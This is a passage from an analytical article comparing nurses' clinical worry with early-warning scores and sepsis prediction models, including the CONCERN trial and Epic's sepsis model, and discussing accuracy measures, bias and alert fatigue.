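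The other large study took place in six emergency departments of New York's Mount Sinai system. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. Over two months, 574 nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a model that was trained on earlier visits and used age, medical history, vital signs and the text of the triage notes.

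The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Accuracy of this kind is a weak yardstick, because the study's figures imply that hospitals admitted only about 20% of these patients. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 80% of the time. The difference is easier to see per 1,000 visits:

| Per 1,000 visits, about 196 of them admissions | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
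| Admissions correctly predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Admissions missed | 69 | 57 |
| Patients wrongly predicted to need admission | 115 | 90 |

The model correctly predicted more of the admissions than the nurses did and made fewer false predictions of admission. When the researchers set the model's threshold at 50% and added the nurse's answer as a vote, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone.

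However, the model was already using the nurses' judgement. One of its strongest inputs was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level that the triage nurse assigns. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* notes that this level rests partly on the nurse's clinical judgement. The nurses also gathered much of the information in the triage notes. The study therefore shows only that a nurse's yes or no adds nothing once a model has the nurse's notes and urgency rating. This fits Grove and Meehl's view that people can be good at gathering facts and worse at combining them.

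### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is arithmetic. A yes-or-no label sorts patients into only two groups, so many of the pairs that make up an AUC are ties, and each tie counts half. The sum then reduces to:

AUC of a yes-or-no label = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

The Mount Sinai nurses' yes-or-no predictions had a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The model's AUC was 0.894 across its full range of probabilities. If the model's predictions were also reduced to yes or no, at the 30% threshold, its AUC would be only about 0.80. So about two-thirds of the apparent gap comes from comparing yes-or-no answers with probabilities. At Mayo, the AUC also fell when the researchers merged five levels into three.

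Grading can't explain all of the differences in accuracy. The Dutch nurses recorded worry only as yes or no and still reached 0.81. If the Chicago nurses lost as much accuracy as the model did at Mount Sinai, that loss would explain less than half of the gap between them and eCART.

The Chicago nurses also had a harder task. They labelled only patients who already counted as high risk, which excluded both the obviously healthy patients and those whom the score had missed. Worry about a patient with normal vital signs, which the Dutch researchers singled out, could therefore hardly appear in the data. The labels "stable/expected" and "managing instability" also didn't show whether a nurse expected the patient to get worse. A nurse might choose the first for a very ill patient whose condition was no surprise, and the second for one whose treatment was already working.

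"Worry" covers very different levels of alarm. When Mayo nurses raised a rating to 2, they called a physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner 93% of the time. When the Dutch nurses worried despite normal vital signs, they called a physician only about 10% of the time. A hospital that measures "nurse worry" needs to specify which level it means.

Whether nurses or software predict better also depends on the outcome. Nurses are well placed to notice that a patient is deteriorating now. Admission from an emergency department depends more on the patient's background, and medical history and age were among the best predictors in the Mount Sinai model. The software can search years of records for this information while the nurse is still asking why the patient came in.

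Time with the patient probably helps. A triage nurse sees a patient for a few minutes and has no earlier visit to compare with, whereas a ward nurse may have looked after the same patient since the day before. But the physicians in Knack and colleagues' study had only 15 minutes and did very well. They may have had less need to know what was normal for each patient, because the patients were critically ill and the question was what was wrong at that moment. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* cites other emergency studies, of heart failure, pneumonia and COVID-19, in which physicians' overall impression roughly matched clinical scores.

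The Mayo result seems to contradict the general finding that experience makes little difference, but only slightly. Nurses in their first year accounted for only 2,165 of the patient-shifts, and the statistical evidence for a difference was modest (P = 0.04). A gap between first-year nurses and everyone else could also reflect a short learning period, as Militello suggested for neonatal nurses, and it doesn't show that a nurse with twenty years on the ward predicts better than one with three.

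Nurses' confidence may be more informative than their seniority. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron and colleagues in which triage nurses correctly predicted admission 68.9% of the time. The nurses did worse than an objective score overall, but better than the score when they felt sure. This seems to conflict with Kahneman's finding that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Triage nurses often learn whether a patient was admitted, and this feedback may teach them when to be confident. Mount Sinai asked nurses a yes-or-no question, which did not record how confident they were.

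Nurses also don't always agree with each other. At Mayo, charge nurses independently rated patients on 611 patient-shifts and gave exactly the same rating as the bedside nurse 70% of the time. They agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time, but two nurses would agree on most patients by chance, because bedside nurses rated about 98% of all patients 0 or 1 at the start of a shift. Circumstances may also affect the ratings. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* lists nurses' workload among the things that could alter how risky a patient seems to them.

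### When worry changes the outcome

All of these comparisons except the admission study have a more fundamental problem, which is that worried nurses act on their worry. If the patient then gets treatment and recovers, the data show no deterioration, and the nurse's correct prediction counts as a false alarm.

The effect can be large. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 60 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Nurses worry about 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. The table compares a ward where nobody acts on the worry with one where early treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 40.

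| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about, and deteriorated | 40 | 20 |
| Worried about, and stayed stable | 60 | 80 |
| Not worried about, but deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not worried about, and stayed stable | 880 | 880 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The nurses' judgement is the same in both columns. If treatment saved all 40 patients, sensitivity would fall to zero and the AUC to 0.45, which is below chance, even though worry would have done the most good on that ward.

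Treatment also distorts the measured accuracy of scores, because staff treat patients for the same abnormal vital signs that raise a score. But the distortion is worst in the cases where worry is most valuable. Suppose a nurse worries about a patient whom the score rates as low risk, and prompt treatment keeps the patient well. The study then counts the nurse's worry as a false alarm and the low score as correct.

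Nurses' worry can also lead to the outcomes it is credited with predicting. At Mayo, a rapid response call followed 63% of rises in worry to a 4 within 24 hours, but nurses can make these calls themselves, so the calls partly reflect their own decisions. Transfer to intensive care is a firmer outcome because a physician has to agree to it, but the physician may be at the bedside only because the nurse called. Nurses contacted a physician or other prescriber after 93% to 98% of rises in worry to 2 or more, depending on the level. Some of the Mayo study's very high AUC may therefore come from worry leading to transfers. The AUC will also leave out some correct warnings because the response to them prevented a transfer. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

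Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether the worry was justified at the time. Romero-Brufau and colleagues had reviewers at Mayo do this, and they confirmed 380 deteriorations in a period with only 76 transfers to intensive care. Most of the confirmed cases must have resolved on the ward, and a study that counted only transfers would have treated them as false alarms. The Dutch follow-up similarly counted interventions that the researchers judged necessary. These methods can count a worry as correct when treatment succeeded, but they rely on opinion instead of a hard outcome. The Mayo reviewers disagreed with one another in 117 of the 380 confirmed cases.

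### Whose deterioration goes unnoticed

Average accuracy can hide differences between groups of patients. In one of the best-documented examples, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, overestimate saturation more often in people with darker skin. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests from general wards in US veterans' hospitals. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, the true level was below 88% for 19.6% of Black patients and 15.6% of White patients. These rates apply to patients who had a blood test, who are likely to be sicker than most.

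When a pulse oximeter overestimates a patient's oxygen saturation, the patient's risk score can be too low. On NEWS2, a reading of 96% adds no points, while a reading of 87% would add 3. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients, and linked these missed cases to higher mortality in hospital.

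Nurses may notice some of what the oximeter misses. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, cite research on patients whose oxygen looked normal. Nurses were 48% more likely to document contact with a physician or other provider in the four hours before a low oxygen level that the oximeter had missed, which suggests they had noticed other signs that the patient was unwell. Unless every patient in the comparison had a blood test, though, part of the link could exist because a nurse's call led to the test that revealed the low level. The notes also don't establish that the nurse was concerned about breathing.

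Nurses also miss many episodes of low oxygen. In *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent*, researchers monitored surgical patients continuously without showing staff the readings. Among 594 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, nurses missed 90% of the episodes in which saturation stayed below 90% for an hour or more. This may be partly because they took readings only every few hours. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on nurses' worry to make up for a faulty measurement.

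Nurses' judgement can also be biased. US research has repeatedly found that clinicians are less likely to treat Black patients' pain than White patients' pain, and some studies have found that Black patients receive less urgent triage levels. It is difficult in such studies to separate bias from differences in illness. But pain and the patient's own complaints are both DENWIS indicators, so a nurse who takes some patients' complaints less seriously will also worry about them less. A formula doesn't remove this problem if it is trained on the decisions that result. Mount Sinai's model used race and the nurse's triage level as inputs, and it was trained to predict which patients physicians had admitted, whether or not those decisions were fair.

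The studies of worry are little help in measuring the bias. Romero-Brufau and colleagues broke down their results by the nurse's experience but not by the patient's race. Both Dutch studies included only native speakers. This matters because patients often supply the reason for worry, as *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found among surgical patients who later had complications. A patient who shares no language with the nurse can't easily report feeling different from yesterday, and the Dutch figures don't show how well worry predicts deterioration in such patients.

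## CONCERN, a risk score built from nurses' own charting

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning score based on signs of worry in what nurses already chart. Hospitals that want to use nurses' worry usually have to ask for it, which gives nurses another form to fill in each shift. A team led by Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, developed CONCERN, which is one of the few such scores tested in a large randomised trial.

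With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. The team's 2021 paper on the idea behind CONCERN, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, notes that electronic records offer nothing as visible and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses type.

### From charting to a coloured icon

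CONCERN relies mainly on when and how often nurses chart, and on what they decide to do, so a patient's score can rise before their measurements become abnormal. Rossetti (2024) gives examples in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. A nurse may take vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires them every six. She may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. She may also chart at hours when nurses seldom do.

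Every hour, the software runs the past 24 hours of data through a set of models and uses those that best fit the patient's situation, such as being five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night. It predicts whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours and shows a green icon for low risk, yellow for increased risk or red for high risk. The icon appears without an alarm on the patient list, the first screen that nurses and physicians see when they log in. Double-clicking it opens a screen with the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours and how the patient compares with others in the hospital.

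The example below follows an invented patient, a 68-year-old man on his third day in hospital with pneumonia. His ward takes vital signs at 10 pm and 4 am. The colours are also invented, but the entries are the kinds the model uses.

| Time | What the nurse does and charts | NEWS2 | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm | Takes routine vital signs, finds a pulse of 62 instead of his usual 90, withholds metoprolol | 0 | Green |
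| Midnight | Takes an extra set of vital signs | 0 | Green |
| 2 am | Takes another extra set, comments that he is slower to answer | 0 | Yellow |
| 4 am | Takes routine vital signs, finds 21 breaths a minute and a systolic pressure of 108 | 3 | Yellow |
| 5 am | Takes another extra set, with the same results | 3 | Red |

NEWS2 gives no points for any pulse from 51 to 90, so the fall from 90 to 62 does not change the score. Soon after 2 am, a physician covering several wards logs in and sees a yellow icon beside a patient nobody has called about. She opens the detail screen, sees that extra vital signs and a withheld drug explain the change, and phones the nurse. If she doesn't log in, the nurse still has to call her.

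*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was developed from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. Rossetti's lecture slides, *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026), give it an AUC of 0.956 on ordinary wards, with a sensitivity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 81%. The scores compared at Yale had positive predictive values of only 6% to 17%, but CONCERN's developers used a broader definition of deterioration that included sepsis and, according to the preprint, rapid response calls, which worried nurses often make themselves.

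### The trial

The trial appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It covered 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States. A computer randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue with usual care. Each health system ran the trial for a year, one starting in October 2020 and the other in October 2021. Escalation rules stayed the same everywhere.

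Rossetti and colleagues analysed 60,893 stays by adults who had been in hospital for more than 24 hours. They excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate or intubate. The table gives the number of stays in which each event occurred first. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the icon.

| First event | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
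|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.42%) | 1,578 (5.66%) | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon, or about four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrest or in readmission within 30 days.

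The trial's preprint reported that CONCERN reduced length of stay by 11.2% (average stays were 6.6 days with the score and 7.2 without it), although its adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. *Nature Medicine* published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96 (0.93–0.99), a 4% reduction, or about seven hours in a week-long stay. Columbia University's project website, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, still gives 11.2%.

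### Why more transfers may be part of the benefit

A transfer to intensive care can mean that a patient got worse, or that staff noticed the decline in time. If the icon prompts staff to move patients earlier, transfers could rise while deaths fall. Other research makes this plausible. *ICU transfer delay and outcome* (2016) followed 3,789 patients whose eCART score had reached a critical level before they went to intensive care. Of those who waited more than six hours, 33.2% died, compared with 24.5% of those transferred sooner. Each extra hour of delay was associated with 3% higher odds of death.

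The CONCERN team looked for the same pattern in 54 trial patients whose score had risen before an unplanned transfer and who later developed sepsis. According to Rossetti's slides, each hour's delay raised the odds of death by 28%, and all the patients who died had been transferred at least 36 hours after the score changed. With so few patients, the 28% estimate is very uncertain. Another follow-up covered 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, and patients from units with the icon died less often than those from usual-care units. But if the icon leads staff to transfer less ill patients, the death rate among transferred patients will fall even if nobody benefits.

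Extra transfers alone could hardly explain the whole fall in deaths. Dividing the observed numbers by the adjusted hazard ratios gives a rough estimate of 281 deaths and 404 transfers without the icon, compared with the 181 deaths and 505 transfers observed. To account for the whole fall, nearly every extra transfer would have had to save a life. Earlier transfers and earlier treatment on the ward could explain some of the rest.

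More transfers also require more beds. Peter Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial favourably for the website JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care capacity before they introduce such a system.

### How much of the effect to believe

A serious weakness of the trial is that its death counts, 181 and 265, appear to exclude patients who died after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. In each group, the deaths, those three other events and the patients discharged alive without any event add up exactly to the total number of stays. If the icon led staff to transfer a patient who then died in intensive care, that stay would count as a transfer, not a death. Most transferred patients survive, so this probably explains only part of the difference in deaths, but a count of all deaths would be more convincing.

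The trial excluded patients whose do-not-resuscitate order came before any of the counted events, which could have a similar effect. A red icon might prompt a physician to discuss an order with a very ill patient, and if the order was written, the patient's later death would not count.

The confidence interval for death also looks too narrow. Patients on the same unit share staff and routines, so their outcomes are not fully independent. Rossetti and colleagues say that they allowed for this, but the usual approximation for unrelated patients gives practically the same interval as theirs:

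Standard error of the log hazard ratio ≈ √(1/181 + 1/265) ≈ 0.096

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.644 × e^(±1.96 × 0.096) ≈ 0.53 to 0.78

If death rates differed between units for reasons unrelated to the icon, the true uncertainty is greater. The correction to the length of stay more than doubled the width of that interval.

Randomising 74 units also balances the groups less reliably than randomising thousands of patients. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group had 9, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for both differences barely changed the result for death, but it shrank the reduction in sepsis from 17.7% to 7.5%. The sepsis result is also weak because sepsis is not among the five outcomes listed in the abstract of the trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical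 Decision Support*.

Staff knew whether their unit had the icon. Staff on units with the icon also received training, posters and pocket cards, so the trial tested the icon together with a campaign about deterioration. Knowing about the icon can't bias a count of deaths, but it can affect decisions about transfer and discharge, as well as the sepsis count, which depended partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. Physicians who worked on both kinds of unit could have become more alert on both, and patients often moved between them, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

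A one-third fall in deaths would be remarkable for an icon that staff don't have to act on. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), alerts went straight to the rapid response team and did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Yin and colleagues pooled trials of other predictive models used outside intensive care and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval (0.61 to 2.31) too wide to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. A large effect is somewhat more plausible for CONCERN because it gives physicians information they would otherwise rarely see, and because its trial excluded many patients who were not expected to survive. Still, a real but smaller reduction seems more likely than the full 35.6%.

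The developers also have an interest in the result. Rossetti's slides disclose that Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. Columbia Technology Ventures' commercial listing, *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, wrongly includes transfers to intensive care among the outcomes that fell. Public money paid for the trial, and the funder had no role in the analysis. But the team treats the algorithm as intellectual property and will not share it, which makes independent testing harder.

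Yin and colleagues searched for trials up to July 2026 and list no second trial of CONCERN. The CONCERN team is now studying the score's use at five health systems, but without randomisation. Researchers have also rebuilt the modelling approach with intensive care records from 208 US hospitals, which tests whether charting predicts deterioration but not whether displaying the score saves lives. Columbia University reports 97% agreement between the score and expert chart review "across 265 patients" at a rural hospital. But Rossetti's slides show that the experts reviewed 37 charts and agreed with the score on 36. They checked only 5 of the 128 patients whose scores had stayed green throughout, and disagreed with the score on one of those five.

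### When the icon changes the charting

The developers trained the model on the charting of nurses who had never seen the icon. Seeing it may change how nurses chart.

If the nurse in the example feels uneasy at midnight but sees a green icon and decides to wait for the 4 am round, the record will contain no extra vital signs. The icon then stays green, which seems to confirm that waiting was right. This is a form of automation bias with an added danger. When a nurse checks a patient less often because of a low NEWS2, the score goes out of date, but the next measurements can correct it. With CONCERN, checking less often also removes some of the evidence that would have raised the score.

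A yellow icon may also lead a nurse to check a stable patient more often, and the extra checks may turn the icon red. That wastes staff time, but a false green can leave a sick patient without help.

Nurses may also change how they chart because they know it affects the icon. A nurse who can't persuade a physician to come might take extra vital signs to turn it red, while one who feels watched might chart less to avoid looking anxious. On a badly staffed night, a worried nurse may have no time for extra checks, so the icon could stay green when staff are least able to notice deterioration.

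Rossetti explains that the team's original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, in case charting patterns changed. After an interim analysis at the first health system, the team decided that the model needed no update and kept the same version throughout. This is reassuring about the early months, but charting habits may take longer to change. Some evidence also suggests that nurses keep up the most useful entries under pressure. When hospitals relaxed charting rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, busy nurses kept recording essentials such as vital signs and cut back on routine entries such as repositioning, according to Rossetti's slides.

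New technology could weaken the signal even if nurses ignore the icon. If a sensor records a patient's pulse every minute, the number of readings no longer shows how often a nurse chose to check. Rossetti expects AI to force changes in how nurses chart and practice, and warns against treating missing data as missed care. In one example, a nurse withholds insulin because the patient's meal is late, and gives crackers instead. An AI agent detects only a missed dose and prompts a junior physician to give it, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low.

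Nurses' charting can also vary with the patient's language. Rossetti reports in slides that nurses typed slightly fewer comments about patients whose first language was not English. A model that relies on comments could underestimate these patients' risk, although the trial's reduction in deaths was larger among them.

### Adding charting to vital signs

A score that also uses the measurements themselves would depend less on how nurses chart. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested such a score using 63,285 intensive care admissions from the 208-hospital database. Of these admissions, 5.4% ended in death or involved a cardiac arrest. Two of CONCERN's leading developers, Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, co-wrote the paper.

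Patients who deteriorated had more measurements. Nurses recorded their blood pressure 35 times on average, compared with 22 times for the others, though the number of nursing notes was the same. The researchers used data from 36 to 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge to compare three ways of predicting deterioration. One was MEWS, the older points-based score. Another was a simple statistical model that used only how often nurses charted each kind of observation. The third combined those counts with the components of MEWS. The main measure was the F-measure, which is high only when both sensitivity and positive predictive value are high:

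F = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

| Information used | F-measure | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.16 | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Charting frequency | 0.19 | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

MEWS produced about seven false alarms for every correct one, and the combination produced about three. The combination still missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated.

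Some of the gain over MEWS probably comes from fitting the combined model to the data rather than from the nurses' charting, whereas MEWS used fixed points and a fixed threshold. The researchers fitted the charting-only model in the same way as the combined model, so comparing those two is fairer. Adding vital signs to charting raised the F-measure from 0.19 to 0.25, but this comparison doesn't show how much charting adds to vital signs.

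The study also used a much simpler model than CONCERN. The database had no clock times, so Wan and colleagues couldn't tell whether a nurse had charted at an unusual hour. Every patient was in intensive care, where staff take frequent measurements of everyone, so the results may not apply to ordinary wards.

*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports similar evidence from the pages that hospital staff send one another. A model that used only the pages had modest accuracy compared with the Epic Deterioration Index, but combining it with the index predicted deterioration better than either did alone.

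## Why experienced nurses discount alerts

An accurate score helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and staff often don't. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. This is usually called alert fatigue, in which staff who get many alerts that need no action come to respond more slowly or not at all. Some nurses respond this way because they have judged, with good reason, that checking is unlikely to be worth the time, and not simply because they are worn out, as the term suggests.

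### False alarms and Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the records company behind the Deterioration Index, released the sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed the other 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

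Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to detect sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians intervened.

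Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that nurses and physicians should have a higher one. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument answers only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold would cut false alarms but miss even more than the 67% of cases missed at the lower one, and the AUC would stay at 0.63. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time.

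In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses gradient boosting, like eCARTv5, and can be retrained on a hospital's own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, and the second version did better at all four. The table gives the range across these systems, at thresholds that caught 60% of cases.

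| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so nurses can receive several alerts for the same patient. If every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

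In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between the two ways of counting. They studied 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, where the second version ran silently and without local retraining. Counted by patient, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one, compared with 0.62 and 24 when counted by prediction. Part of this difference arises because counting by prediction covers only the next eight hours, so an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false. But counting by patient also overstates accuracy, because it uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts.

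Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms had muted later alerts about patients who went on to develop sepsis.

The model may also be less accurate for ward nurses than for emergency nurses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained second version of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.82 on wards.

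A 2026 meta-analysis found a pooled AUC of only 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic responds in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models, which is fair. Epic's separate model for children has done worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 3%. Many false alarms were hard to avoid because sepsis occurred in only about one visit in 900, but the missed cases are the more serious failure.

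Comparing a flagged patient's risk with the average patient's is one way to judge how far a nurse should discount an alert. In the 2021 Michigan study, flagged patients were only 1.8 times as likely as the average patient to have sepsis. For the second version, the figures from the four health systems give a ratio of about 3 to 11. Nurses had good reason to give little weight to the first version's alerts, but the same habit would be a mistake at a hospital where the ratio is 11. They could easily have kept the habit, because all four systems delivered both versions' alerts through the same workflow.

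The burden of answering an alert matters as much as the chance that it is correct. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That false-alert rate would be very good for any of these scores. But Mitchell said hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk.

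### Alerts that come after the nurse already knows

A correct alert can still be useless if the patient would have been treated on time without it. Of the 843 septic patients whom the first version of Epic's sepsis model flagged at Michigan, 660 got timely antibiotics anyway. The 183 who were treated late made up about one in 38 of all flagged hospital stays.

The first version used antibiotics as an input, which helps explain late alerts. Suppose a nurse phones a physician at 4:00 pm about a feverish, confused patient, and the physician orders antibiotics at 4:30. The order raises the patient's score, and at 4:45 the nurse gets an alert about the patient she already called about. Unless a study excludes such alerts, it will count them as successes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63%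 when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The second version performs better. In the four-system study, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is.

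Both studies used the time of an order for tests or antibiotics as the time of recognition, but nurses often suspect infection before the order. In *Detecting sepsis*, nurses suspected infection earlier than physicians and other prescribers did in patients who later went to intensive care. A nurse may therefore already suspect infection when an alert arrives an hour before the order.

The BioButton, the chest sensor that Melissa Beebe criticised, shows how hard it is to establish whether the nurse or the device noticed a problem first. UC Davis Health introduced it on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Beebe told Scientific American that she often followed its alarms and found nothing, while her own "internal alerts" pointed elsewhere. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe said the hospital was finding that nurses caught problems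 "much faster" than the device in the very sick patients who stood to gain most from an alert.

UC Davis Health gave a narrower account, saying that it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring. This is compatible with Beebe's account but doesn't mention the nurses' speed. Neither side gave figures, and Beebe is a union representative who had questioned the device before it arrived. Still, both accounts support the nurses who discounted its alerts.

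An alert that comes late for the nurse may still be timely for a physician covering several wards or a colleague who has just come on shift, since they may not know about the patient at all.

### Alerts that give no reason

Beebe also found the BioButton's alerts "vague" because they flagged a change in vital signs without specifics. In *Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (2026), Scott, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of nurses who had used AI tools at work and found that common obstacles similarly included output that was inconsistent or lacked context.

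*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz et al., 2022) gives the most detailed account of what staff want from a deterioration score. It reports interviews with eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two hospitals, one to six months after they began using CONCERN's coloured icon. They wanted to know how the score works in general and which entries had changed the colour for a particular patient. Published trials would increase their trust, and so would hearing from a colleague about a patient whose deterioration the score had helped to detect. Some also wanted a recommended action, while others were content with a prompt to look more closely. One physician wanted proof that the score was fair to all groups of patients.

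None of the clinicians asked for an accuracy figure unprompted. They judged the score mainly by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient, and one nurse said that a green icon on a patient she was worried about would weaken her trust. Agreement is a natural test but a poor one, because a nurse would fully trust a score that always agreed with her, yet it would add nothing to what she knew. She can learn most from the score when it disagrees with her, which is also when she is most inclined to dismiss it.

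The same nurse said she could point to a red icon as evidence when she wanted a physician to step in, so an alert may help her get a response even when she has already noticed the problem.

Nurses and prescribers mostly gave similar answers, but only nurses worried about whether they were charting "correctly" for the score. Some had changed their charting, or said they would, to make the colour match their view of the patient, although 17 interviews can't show how common this is. They also provide little evidence about the most experienced staff, since the clinicians averaged five years in their profession and none worked in intensive care. The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have discouraged blunt criticism.

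The lack of a reason partly justifies discounting an alert, because a nurse who can't see what raised the score can't tell whether it rests on an old reading or a long-standing condition. Epic said in 2021 that its customers have "complete transparency" into its sepsis model, but those customers are hospitals, and documents in a hospital's offices are little help to a nurse during a night shift. An unexplained alert can still be right, and a brief look at the patient is quicker than working out the model's logic. Explanations can also mislead, because many of the clinicians wanted to know the one value that had turned the icon yellow, and a machine-learning prediction often has no single cause.

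### Alerts built on the wrong signs

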